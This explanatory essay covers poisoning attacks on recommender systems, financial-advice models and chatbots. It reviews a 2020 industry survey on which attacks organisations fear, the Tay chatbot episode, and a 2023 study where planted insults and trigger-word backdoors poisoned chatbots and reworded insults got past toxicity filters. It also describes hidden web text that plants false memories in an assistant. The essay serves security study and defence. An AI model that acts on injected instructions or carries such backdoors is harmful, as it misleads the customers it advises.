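# Poisoning attacks on recommender systems and financial-advice models, and why organisations fear manipulated output

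## How poisoning works and what integrity means

A poisoning attack corrupts a machine-learning model, or the data it learns from, so that its later output is wrong in a way the attacker wants. Training adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until its output fits the examples in that data. No programmer writes the rules, so anyone who can change the examples can change the model's behaviour without touching the program. The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's classification of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

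A recommender system ranks items for a user, usually by learning from the behaviour of many users. A financial-advice model suggests financial products, investments or money decisions to a customer. Both influence what people buy, which gives sellers a reason to tamper with them.

### From a click to a ranked list

An imaginary savings app shows each customer a list of ten funds and has a chat assistant that answers questions about them. The app records what customers view, buy and rate. Every night, it trains a model to find patterns in that record, for instance by matrix factorisation, which describes each customer and each fund by a short list of numbers. When a customer opens the app, the model scores every fund for that customer, and the app shows the ten with the highest scores. The app then adds the customer's clicks to the record for the next night's training.

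Suppose a recommender's training consists only of counting how many customers viewed each pair of funds. Of 200 customers who viewed a large index fund, 40 also viewed fund A and 10 viewed fund B, so the recommender ranks A above B for anyone interested in the index fund. The promoter of B then opens 50 accounts and uses each one to view the index fund and then B. This raises B's count to 60, ahead of A's 40. Of the 250 customers, 50 are now fake, so the poisoning rate (the share of the training data that the attacker controls) is 20 per cent. Real recommenders weigh much more evidence, so only experiments can show what rate an attacker needs.

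The attacker in that example didn't break into anything. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a catalogue by authors from Microsoft and Harvard, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) explain that poisoning in general requires no special privileges, and that the attacker may be an ordinary authorised user who sends junk instead of honest traffic. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists only two routes, a compromised supplier and prior access to the system. It omits ordinary user accounts, which are the easiest way to poison a recommender.

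There are other ways to poison the chat assistant. Its language model learned from text scraped from the web, and publishers of such datasets may distribute them as a list of addresses. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, gives a hypothetical case from finance. A company trains its models on oil-futures data from a well-known and trusted website, an attacker breaks into the website, and nothing in the training process distinguishes the tainted figures from the real ones.

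Few firms train a language model from scratch. The app's developers more likely downloaded a finished set of weights and trained it a little further on their own data, which engineers call fine-tuning. An attacker can offer doctored weights for download, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which hidden behaviours survived the fine-tuning.

When a customer asks a question, the assistant may also fetch web pages or documents and add them to the model's input. The model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text, so a sentence on a fetched page can work as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues list pushing fraudulent products as one use of such attacks. The assistant also has a memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations, and a false note there can affect every later answer to that user.

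### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security engineers sort attacks by the property they violate. As Siva Kumar and colleagues define these properties, confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the data, the algorithm and the model; integrity means that only they can modify the system; and availability means that they can reach it.

The definition of integrity fits the savings app badly, because the promoter's 50 accounts were, as far as the app could tell, authorised to click. Vassilev and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at the result. In their account, an attacker violates integrity by forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. One can also keep the older idea and say that the promoter had a right to click but no right to rewrite other people's lists. Integrity then covers the output as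 well as the data, and it fails when someone alters either without the right to do so.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Property under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong | Integrity |
| Targeted poisoning | Corrupts training so that the output changes for a few chosen cases | Integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | Corrupts training so that a chosen trigger in the input produces a chosen output | Integrity |
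| Indiscriminate poisoning | Corrupts training so that the output gets worse for everyone | Availability |
| Model stealing | Sends queries to a model and builds a copy from the answers | Confidentiality |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data, or something close to it, from the model | Confidentiality |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | Confidentiality |

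Evasion and poisoning are easy to confuse because both lead to a wrong answer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, distinguishes them by which data the attacker can change. In evasion, the attacker changes only the data given to a finished model, while in poisoning the attacker can change the training data too. A borrower who words an application so that a credit model misjudges it has evaded the model, which will still assess the next applicant normally. If the borrower had poisoned the model instead, the error would have stayed in the model after that application.

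Financial firms also have reason to worry about confidentiality. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that researchers copied a credit-risk model on BigML, a commercial service, with 1,150 queries and within ten minutes. Vassilev and colleagues explain that model inversion yields images that resemble the training data, not the training data itself. They add that attackers often steal a model to prepare for a further attack. With a copy of the weights, an attacker can prepare a much stronger attack on the original, so a loss of confidentiality may lead to a loss of integrity.

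Researchers disagree about whether indiscriminate poisoning is an attack on integrity or availability. Siva Kumar and colleagues put all poisoning under integrity, although they compare the indiscriminate kind to a denial of service, an attack that stops legitimate users from using a system. Marshall and colleagues describe damage to the dataset's integrity and make the same comparison. Vassilev and colleagues count it as an attack on availability, as do Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*. Availability seems the better category, because a recommender that ranks badly for everybody has in effect stopped working, even if it still lists ten funds. The choice affects any count of what organisations fear, because the answer "poisoning" could be counted under either category.

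### What the attacker corrupts, and to what end

The fake accounts were a case of data poisoning, in which the attacker adds or changes training data. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model's weights or the updates used to build them. For example, an attacker could post altered weights on a download site. An attacker could also target federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and send weight changes to a server that merges them. If the savings app worked this way, a group of hijacked phones could send changes that favour fund B.

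Memory poisoning plants information in an assistant's saved memory without changing the model's weights. For example, a customer asks the assistant to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page gets it to record that the customer trusts a certain bank. Months later, when the customer asks about mortgages, the assistant mentions that bank first. In a related attack, a fetched page skews only the current answer and leaves nothing in memory. Vassilev and colleagues class such pages as indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions that reach a model through outside material rather than from its user.

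Attackers also differ in how much of the output they want to change. In an indiscriminate attack on the savings app, a rival firm might flood it with random ratings until the lists are useless to everyone. A modest share of bad data can do a lot of damage. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, in which a poisoning rate of 8 per cent changed the dose by about 75 per cent for half of the patients. But Vassilev and colleagues write that ordinary accuracy monitoring usually detects an attack that degrades the whole model.

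A targeted attack is harder to notice. Fund B moves up the list for people who looked at the index fund, while everyone else's list stays the same. Cinà and colleagues describe a similar attack on email, in which a company sends someone a lot of spam containing a competitor's name until the filter starts discarding the competitor's genuine promotions. The filter still sorts other mail correctly, so measuring its overall accuracy would not reveal the attack. A customer of the poisoned savings app would notice at most a slightly odd suggestion, which unpoisoned recommenders also often make.

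A backdoor changes a model's output only when the input contains a trigger. In the standard demonstration, which Cinà and colleagues describe, a traffic-sign classifier mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a yellow sticker on them. An advice model with a backdoor could answer sensibly until a question named a particular employer's pension scheme, and then recommend the attacker's product. Vassilev and colleagues treat backdoor attacks on predictive models as requiring control over the input as well as the training data, since somebody has to insert the trigger. With an advice model, control over the training data may be enough, because the attacker could choose a trigger phrase that customers already type.

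### Models that retrain on their users

Vassilev and colleagues say poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training process. This is fair for a model that its makers train once on data they gathered privately. The attacker has to reach the data before training starts and guess what effect a change will have, with no second attempt.

A recommender lacks most of that protection. O'Reilly's *Known Security Risks of ML Systems* explains that many models run in a loop in which the operator keeps collecting new data and retraining on it, and an attacker can contaminate the data as it comes in. In all the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list, attackers exploited such a loop. The incidents include the attack on Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot; a campaign of millions of emails meant to spoil Gmail's spam filter; and altered ransomware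 samples that reached VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and led it to misclassify that ransomware family. In each case the attackers made their samples after the system was in public use and relied on the next update to include them.

In the savings app, this loop lets the promoter of B check the list each morning and adjust the fake accounts. The promoter also controls the labels, because each click is both a training example and its label. Where labels come from an independent source, such as antivirus signatures for malware samples, an attacker controls only the examples. If B reaches the top ten, genuine customers will click on it because they see it there, and the next night's training run will count those clicks as evidence of real interest. Deleting the 50 fake accounts at that stage may not correct the list.

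Retraining can also work against the attacker. New legitimate data dilutes the poisoned data, and Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors in federated learning fade unless the compromised participants keep taking part. A manipulation is more likely to last if it changes what real users see and therefore how they behave, because their behaviour then produces new training data that supports it.

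### The parts of a threat model

An attacker who controls all of a model's training data can corrupt almost any model, so saying that a system is vulnerable to poisoning means little without a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and change. Biggio and Roli set out a framework based on the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, applies a version of it to poisoning.

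The attacker's goal covers which property to violate, whether to affect a few cases or all of them, and whether the attacker needs one particular wrong output or will accept any. Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), which stands for the training data, the features that the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A white-box attacker knows all four, which is rare in practice but useful to assume when testing a defence against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little, but usually something, since anyone can guess that a fund recommender learns from which funds people view. Such an attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model, prepare the poison against the substitute and hope that it also works on the real model. Most black-box poisoning in the literature works this way, according to Cinà and colleagues.

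Capability covers how much data the attacker can add or change, and under what constraints. Once all this is fixed, the attack becomes an optimisation problem with two levels. Write D for the honest data and P for the poison. The operator, unaware of P, trains on both and arrives at the weights

w\*(P) = the w that minimises the training loss on D ∪ P.

The attacker searches all the P within reach for the one whose w\*(P) best serves the goal. Evaluating each P requires retraining the model or estimating the result, so exact solutions take a lot of computation for large models, and attackers often use rules of thumb instead.

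For the savings app, a threat model might describe a fund promoter who wants B in the top ten for customers interested in index funds. The promoter sees only the lists that the app shows to their own accounts, and can open a few hundred accounts but cannot edit anyone else's record. Marshall and colleagues take the defender's side and ask engineers to settle, in a security review, who can contribute to the training data, whether the system trains on what users submit, how anyone would know if the outputs were wrong but raised no errors, and whether the team can go back to an earlier version of the model. The app's owners would have to answer that anyone with an account can contribute and that the system retrains on the result every night. Their answers to the other two questions depend on whether they kept records of data and models from before the attack.

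## What 28 organisations said they feared in 2020

A team at Microsoft published an early attempt to find out which attacks on machine learning worry the organisations that use it. *Adversarial Machine Learning-Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews at 28 organisations, 18 of them large and 10 small or medium-sized. Ten of the 28 worked in cybersecurity and two were banks. At each organisation, the interviewers aimed to interview both the person who built the machine-learning models and the person who secured the organisation's systems.

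The interviewers went through a list of eleven attacks and asked respondents to pick the single attack that would affect their organisation most. The list matches the one in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, the 2019 catalogue whose first author, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, also led the interviews. The table shows the respondents' answers beside the property that the catalogue lists for each attack.

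| Attack | Answers | Property, according to the 2019 catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | Integrity |
| Model stealing | 6 | Confidentiality |
| Model inversion | 4 | Confidentiality |
| Backdoored models | 4 | Integrity and confidentiality |
| Membership inference | 3 | Confidentiality |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 2 | Integrity |
| Five other attacks | 0 each | Various |

The five attacks that nobody chose were reprogramming a model to do a different job, adversarial examples in the physical world, a malicious provider recovering a customer's training data, attacks on the supply chain for ready-made models, and attacks through ordinary software bugs.

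One of the organisations was a medium-sized financial-technology firm that used machine learning to suggest tips and financial products to its customers. It worried about an "inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay", the Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse in 2016. The comparison suggests that the firm feared public embarrassment, such as offensive or absurd advice appearing under its name. The quotation doesn't make clear whether the firm had also considered a different kind of harm, such as a fund promoter quietly moving one product up the list.

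### Integrity against confidentiality

Poisoning clearly leads the table, but the gap is narrower when the answers are grouped by property. Integrity attacks (poisoning, backdoored models and adversarial examples) drew 16 answers (10 + 4 + 2), and confidentiality attacks (model stealing, model inversion and membership inference) drew 13 (6 + 4 + 3).

Integrity keeps this narrow lead only if backdoors count as attacks on integrity alone. Siva Kumar and colleagues list them under both integrity and confidentiality, and describe a backdoor as the work of a malicious party to whom the customer has handed over the training. Counting the four backdoor answers on both sides gives 16 for integrity and 17 for confidentiality, and leaving them out gives 12 and 13. There is a good case for counting them under integrity alone, because the purpose of a backdoor is to produce an output that the attacker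 has chosen, but the lead then depends on those four answers.

The table also doesn't separate targeted from indiscriminate poisoning, so the ten poisoning answers may cover both. Indiscriminate poisoning fits better under availability than integrity. If three of the ten organisations meant that kind, integrity and confidentiality would tie at 13.

The answers also add up to 29, although there were 28 organisations and each was supposed to name one attack. One organisation may have given two answers, or one of the figures may be wrong. Poisoning ranks first either way, but a single answer matters more when the two groups are only three answers apart.

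Kumar and colleagues also write that organisations care most about attacks that could lead to a breach of privacy, but their table gives this limited support. Model inversion and membership inference, the two attacks respondents chose that expose personal information in training data, received seven answers combined, compared with ten for poisoning. Privacy ranks above poisoning only if the six answers for model stealing are included. But Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, describe a stolen model mainly as a loss of intellectual property, so firms that chose model stealing may not have been thinking of their customers' privacy.

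Backdooring a model is a form of poisoning, and adding its four answers raises the poisoning total to 14 of the 29, one more than all the confidentiality attacks together. The interviews therefore give stronger support to the claim that poisoning was the leading worry than to the broader claim that organisations put integrity before confidentiality.

### How much weight 28 interviews can bear

Ten of the 28 organisations (36 per cent) named poisoning, so most named something else. If the 28 had been a random sample of all organisations that use machine learning, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share naming poisoning would run from about 21 to 54 per cent.

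The gap between first and second place is also weaker than it looks. Suppose that organisations were in truth just as likely to name model stealing as poisoning. The 16 answers that went to one or the other would then behave like 16 tosses of a fair coin, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would be

2 × [C(16,10) + C(16,11) + … + C(16,16)] / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.45,

where C(16,k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 16 tosses. A gap of that size would turn up almost half the time by luck. The same calculation for 16 integrity answers against 13 for confidentiality gives about 0.71. On the other hand, organisations choosing blindly from the list of eleven would have given each attack two or three answers, and ten is far above that. Poisoning was evidently among the leading worries in this group, though the numbers are too small to establish that it came first among organisations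 in general.

The sample was not random. More than a third of the 28 organisations were cybersecurity firms, and none were start-ups. Cybersecurity firms often train their models on files and traffic that attackers have produced, so poisoning may have seemed a more immediate problem to them than to a retailer or a hospital. This is a guess, because the table doesn't show how the answers varied by sector. Only two of the organisations were banks, so the results can't support any general statement about finance. The financial-technology firm's remark is best read as an example of a worry, with no indication of how common it was.

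The list of attacks may also have shaped the answers. People tend to choose from the options they are given, and a list can split votes for one concern across several entries. Three entries covered leaked training data (model inversion, membership inference and a malicious provider), while one covered poisoning through training data. The split did not affect first place, since the three entries together drew only seven answers.

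The interviewers may themselves have put Tay into the respondents' minds. Siva Kumar and colleagues use Tay to illustrate poisoning in their 2019 catalogue, and the interviewers may have explained the attacks in the same way. The interviewers also came from the company that had built Tay, which would have made it an obvious example to bring up. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that Tay's fame is "perhaps" why businesses had noticed poisoning, but they could not test this, because they had not asked people what they knew about Tay or compared their answers with answers from before 2016.

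There was probably some bias in the opposite direction too. While testing the catalogue at Microsoft and with 23 outside partners, Siva Kumar and colleagues frequently saw software developers and lawyers interpret an unfamiliar attack on machine learning as a familiar one, such as data theft. Respondents who did the same would have leaned towards the confidentiality attacks. If this affected the interviews, the ten answers for poisoning understate the worry about it.

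Finally, the question was about impact, so an organisation could name poisoning as the most damaging attack while thinking it very unlikely to happen. Because each organisation made a single choice, a firm that was very worried about poisoning also counted the same as one that was barely worried.

### A worry that few had acted on

The other findings suggest that many of the organisations did not see attacks on machine learning as urgent. Kumar and colleagues report that 22 of 25 organisations did not secure their machine-learning systems against such attacks. Only 6 of the 28 were prepared to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, whose daily concern was phishing, said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

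Organisations may fear an attack but do nothing about it, especially when nobody knows what to do. Kumar and colleagues concluded that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their models, detect an attack or respond to one. An analyst can scan an organisation's computers for a newly discovered flaw in ordinary software, but no comparable scan existed for machine-learning systems. It was also unclear which evidence an investigator should examine after an attack (the model file, the training data, users' queries) or how to tell whether a repaired model was safe. Because of these gaps, Kumar and colleagues proposed changes to how companies develop secure software, and the ranking of attacks was a smaller part of their paper.

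But a lack of tools doesn't fully explain the low priority. The analyst who was busy with phishing regularly faced real attacks, while attacks on models came mostly from researchers, so it was sensible to spend limited time on phishing first. The table ranks only attacks on models, and many of these organisations gave all of them a much lower priority than the attacks they already dealt with.

### How later papers shortened the result

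Most of these qualifications disappeared when other researchers cited the interviews. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) describes poisoning in its abstract as "the number one concern" of industry practitioners, and says in its introduction that companies are "significantly more afraid" of it than of other attacks on machine learning. Kumar and colleagues reported no statistical test, and a margin of 10 to 6 would not have passed one, but readers of a scientific paper may take "significantly" to mean that one was run.

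*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, refers to "28 organizations whose largest concern were poisoning attacks". This gives the impression that all 28 agreed, when at least 18 of them had given a different answer. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà and colleagues cite the interviews for the statement that companies working with machine learning consider poisoning the most feared threat "today". They don't mention the sample, and they present a finding from 2020 as current.

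The broadest version of this claim is in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, where Cinà and colleagues cite a recent survey for the statement that "poisoning is the largest concern for ML deployment in industry". Taken literally, this ranks poisoning above every other difficulty companies face in deploying a model. The 2020 interviews could not have established that, because the list contained only attacks. People describing deployment more generally mention other problems. Paleyes and colleagues cite a survey of 2,473 organisations by the market-research firm IDC, in which the main reasons for failed AI projects were a lack of expertise, bias in the data and high costs.

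Paleyes and colleagues may have reported fears as incidents. Immediately after citing Kumar and colleagues, they introduce data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion as the "three most common attacks reported in practice", but give no source for the ranking. The same three attacks top the 2020 table in the same order, with backdoored models tied with inversion. If the ranking came from that table, it shows what organisations worried about, not how often they were attacked. The examples that follow don't establish how common the attacks were either, because Tay is the only named incident and the others are researchers' experiments.

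Of these papers, the one by Schwarzschild and colleagues does the most to check whether the fear was justified. They tested four published poisoning attacks on image classifiers, first in conditions close to those of the original experiments, where the attacks succeeded in 69 to 92 per cent of trials. They then changed the conditions one at a time. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, a routine step in deep learning, cut one attack's success rate from 92 to 51 per cent and another's from 88 to 19 per cent. A third attack's rate fell from 69 to as low as 18 per cent against a more widely used type of network.

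They also found that the poisoning rate is a poor basis for comparing attacks, because the same percentage can produce very different results in datasets of different sizes. The experiments used images, and a recommender that retrains on its users' clicks gives an attacker opportunities that an image classifier doesn't. Still, the experiments show that the success rates published before Kumar and colleagues' paper appeared were a poor guide to the danger in practice.

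A more recent citation, in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), is closer to the original conclusion. This user study, partly inspired by the 2020 interviews, cites them for the finding that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. That finding doesn't depend on the order of the attacks in the table, where the backdoors go or the missing explanation for the 29th answer.

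## Microsoft's Tay chatbot, 2016

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched an experimental chatbot, Tay, on Twitter. It took Tay offline the next day because the bot had been posting racist and antisemitic tweets. Tay has since become a standard example of poisoning, and a financial-technology firm mentioned it in the 2020 interviews. But the published evidence doesn't establish that anyone corrupted the data Tay learned from. Users could make Tay repeat their words on command, which required no learning.

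### One day on Twitter

Tay came from Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. The company already ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users. Peter Lee, the head of research, wrote in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that Tay was a first attempt to find out whether a similar bot would appeal to people in a very different culture. It was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24.

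Lee wrote that the developers had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before the launch. They chose Twitter because it had many users, and expected the bot to improve as more people talked to it. According to WGBH (2016), Microsoft promised on its website, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, someone posted a link to Tay's account on the message board 4chan a few hours after the launch and urged others to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay was soon denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler. It signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now", and Snopes (2016) reported that it went offline less than a day after launch. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets.

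Lee apologised on Friday. He accepted full responsibility and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, which he didn't identify. He wrote that the developers had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

NDTV recalled an earlier example of the danger, *Bot or Not?*, a 2014 game by Anthony Garvan in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a bot. The bot learned from its earlier conversations and began to misbehave after the game became popular on Reddit.

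### Echo or learning

Users could have made Tay offensive in two different ways. In the first, a user sent Tay "repeat after me" and a phrase, and Tay tweeted the phrase. The command didn't have to change the model, and the repeated tweets would have stopped when people stopped sending it. This is closer to evasion than to poisoning, because the attacker uses one input to get one bad output.

The second way is data poisoning. If Microsoft fed users' tweets back into Tay's training, hostile users could have supplied enough abuse to change how it answered everyone. Tay would then have insulted people who asked it harmless questions, even after the attackers left.

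Most accounts combine the two explanations. Another press report in the AI Incident Database describes Tay as first repeating what trolls told it and later learning to say similar things unprompted. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* presents Tay simply as a case of manipulated learning. IFLScience instead blames Tay's echoing of users and the lack of any filter for abuse. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) also focuses on an exploitable command. It argues that the root cause was poor software testing, and criticises the idea that a bot will learn to be racist if people troll it for long enough.

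There is good evidence that Tay repeated users' text on command. Several accounts from the time describe the command, and anyone reading an exchange could see the request next to the repetition. Lee's reference to a specific vulnerability also fits an overlooked command better than it fits learning, because Microsoft had advertised learning as a feature.

The evidence for learning is weaker. Part of it is the slogan on Microsoft's website and an emailed company statement, quoted by Snopes, that included the words "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". These indicate that Microsoft meant Tay to learn from its users, but not how quickly. If the developers had planned to retrain Tay once a week, it would have learned nothing from Twitter, because it lasted less than a day.

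The rest of the evidence comes from offensive replies that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". One report in the AI Incident Database treats this as language Tay had picked up from the trolls. Another mentions two tweets about Caitlyn Jenner, one admiring and one transphobic, and notes that no user had asked Tay to repeat either.

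Replies like these could also have come from the data Microsoft used before the launch. The company's website described this as public data that it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered". If the cleaning missed some abuse, Tay could have been offensive without any attack. Exploring Possibility Space linked to a commentary making this argument, titled "toxic before human contact". This explanation fits the two tweets about Jenner at least as well as poisoning does, since public posts would have contained both praise and insults, while the trolls presumably sent mostly insults.

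Whether Tay learned from the trolls could be settled by comparing its answers to the same harmless questions before and after the flood of abuse, or by a log of when Microsoft updated the model and with which tweets. Microsoft never published either, and it didn't release Tay's design or say how many of the offensive tweets simply repeated users' words. It is well established from public evidence that Tay repeated what users told it to say. It is plausible, but unproven, that it also learned from them.

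### How MITRE classifies the case

In 2020 MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations released a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which they renamed ATLAS in 2021, according to Law. Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of the earlier version, lists the episode as "Tay Poisoning". Microsoft built Tay and could have objected to that title, so the title is some evidence for the learning account, but it doesn't explain how the attack worked.

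The entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) divides the attack into four steps:

1. The attackers reached the model through ordinary Twitter messages.
2. They gained a way into its training data, because Tay used its conversations to improve. The catalogue files this under compromise of the data supply chain.
3. They poisoned the training data with repeated racist and offensive messages.
4. The model's integrity eroded, and Tay repeated the language unprompted to innocent users.

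In the third step, MITRE merges the two mechanisms by saying that the attackers used the "repeat after me" command to skew the dataset. If Tay was learning from users' tweets, an abusive tweet would have entered the data whether or not Tay repeated it. Repeating it would have affected training only if Tay also learned from its own output.

The case also doesn't fit well under the technique the catalogue assigns it to. MITRE describes poisoned data as a way to embed vulnerabilities that may be hard to detect and that a trigger activates later. Tay's behaviour was obvious and needed no trigger.

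The catalogue lists the same technique for the altered ransomware samples that reached VirusTotal, where the evidence of a changed output is more direct. Several security vendors began to classify the files as members of the original ransomware family, even though most of the samples wouldn't run. Nobody has published an equivalent before-and-after comparison for Tay.

### A laboratory reconstruction

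In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) tested whether hostile users could poison a chatbot that trains on its conversations. They treat Tay as a real case of this attack, but their source is Lee's post, which doesn't explain how Tay went wrong. Their experiments are better evidence that Tay could have been poisoned this way than that it was.

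The researchers used two chatbots. They made the first, DD-BART, by fine-tuning a language model with 140 million parameters (adjustable weights) on 13,118 everyday conversations. The second was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on dialogues chosen to show qualities such as empathy and knowledge. For practical and ethical reasons, other chatbots stood in for human users. Each of the two chatbots took part in 24,000 conversations of ten turns, and the researchers then retrained it on a random half of the resulting examples. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

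A training example consisted of a user's line, r, and the three turns before it, c. Retraining adjusted the weights to increase

log p(r₁ | c) + log p(r₂ | c, r₁) + … ,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive words or word fragments of the line. In other words, the bot learned to say what a user had said in the same situation. The researchers left out lines by the bot itself, because training on them would reinforce its mistakes.

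The attacker was an automated agent posing as a user, so it controlled only one side of the conversations it joined. It could still poison the bot because the bot learned to imitate users' replies. When the bot said something harmless and the agent answered with an insult, the exchange became a training example in which an insult was the right reply to a harmless remark.

In an indiscriminate attack, the agent inserted abuse wherever it could to make the bot abusive in general. The table shows the percentage of replies that were abusive after retraining, when the agent's insults came from a chatbot trained on abusive Reddit comments. The injection rate is the share of conversations that contained at least one planted insult, so the poisoning rate could not exceed it.

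| Injection rate | DD-BART, harmless messages | DD-BART, abusive messages | BlenderBot, harmless messages | BlenderBot, abusive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 20.7 | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 37.8 | 2.7 | 24.4 |
| 20% | 12.2 | 52.9 | 5.6 | 34.2 |
| 30% | 22.0 | 60.5 | 7.6 | 40.1 |
| 40% | 35.4 | 66.5 | 8.7 | 42.9 |

These figures are probably too low, because the classifier that counted the abusive replies missed about a third of abusive lines in its own tests.

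When 1 per cent of its training conversations contained insults, DD-BART gave an abusive reply to about one abusive message in ten, but to one harmless message in 800. If Tay did learn from its users, it may also have been much more abusive to trolls than to other people. The trolls would probably have needed a large share of its conversations to make it insult innocent users often. They may have had one after the post on 4chan, but Microsoft didn't publish the figure.

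The insults also had to suit the conversation. At an injection rate of 30 per cent, random lines from a collection of abusive tweets made DD-BART reply abusively to only 1.5 per cent of harmless messages, compared with 22 per cent for insults written as replies. An attacker could also get suitable insults by giving a public language model an example of a rude reply. This was easier to set up than training a chatbot, but usually less effective on harmless messages.

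A backdoor attack was meant to make the bot abusive only after a single trigger word, such as "manifesto" or "flexibly". The agent sent a harmless message containing the trigger, let the bot reply and then sent an insult. The trigger was still among the previous three turns, so retraining linked it to the insult. At an injection rate of 10 per cent, when about 4 per cent of the users' lines were planted insults, DD-BART gave abusive replies to 75 per cent of messages with the trigger and 1.3 per cent of harmless messages without it.

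BlenderBot resisted this attack when the insults were varied, and its rate for messages with the trigger never rose above about 8 per cent. More repetitive insults raised the rate to 71 per cent at an injection rate of 10 per cent, and to 99.5 per cent at 30 per cent, but an operator could spot them more easily. Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot's carefully chosen training data protected it. The experiments can't confirm this, because BlenderBot was also a larger model and the researchers retrained it with different settings.

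### How the toxicity filters fared

The researchers then tried defences that use a classifier to detect abusive language. A filter can remove abusive lines before retraining, and a second filter can also screen the bot's replies. Or the operator can leave the abuse in the data but label it, then ask the finished model for clean replies. The table shows the percentage of abusive messages that drew an abusive reply at an injection rate of 30 per cent. In the disguised attack, the attacker reworded the insults to get past a filter.

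| Defence | DD-BART, plain attack | DD-BART, disguised attack | BlenderBot, plain attack | BlenderBot, disguised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 56.8 | 40.1 | 33.8 |
| Researchers' filter before retraining | 5.9 | 36.7 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
| Perspective, a public filter, before retraining | 10.9 | 31.0 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Researchers' filter before retraining and on replies | 5.4 | 18.2 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
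| Labels in the training data | 6.6 | 33.5 | 2.1 | 16.4 |

The filters look very effective against the plain attack, but the test favoured the researchers' own filter. They used the same classifier to choose the attacker's most abusive lines, to remove abusive lines from the data and to count abusive replies at the end, so abuse that the filter missed could also have gone uncounted. Perspective, a separate system, did less well. The researchers had to make it stricter than recommended because it caught only 17 per cent of the planted abuse at the usual setting.

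The attacker disguised the insults by replacing words with synonyms until a publicly available classifier no longer flagged the line, which required no access to the operator's filter. Screening both the data and the replies worked best overall, but DD-BART still answered 18 per cent of abusive messages with abuse. Filtering the training data cut the success rate of the backdoor in DD-BART from 90 to 0.02 per cent when the attack was plain, but only from 62 to 47 per cent when it was disguised. The same filter kept the disguised backdoor's success rate below 3 per cent in BlenderBot, because few of the reworded insults got past the researchers' classifier.

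A filter also has to be trained on the kind of abuse it will face. When the researchers trained one only on insults, the share of planted lines it caught fell from 97 to 70 per cent for DD-BART and from 96 to 60 per cent for BlenderBot.

These results may not apply to the much larger chatbots that companies run now. Weeks and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT, for example, because retraining it requires access that the public doesn't have. Their simulated users may also behave differently from real people, and the researchers didn't model an operator who looks for suspicious accounts and blocks them. The setting is still relevant because, as they note, the makers of ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika say they train on users' conversations.

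### Tay compared with a recommender or financial adviser

Tay is a warning for anyone who lets the public contribute to a model's training data. If Tay did learn from users' messages, its attackers had the same kind of access as the fund promoter with fake accounts on the savings app.

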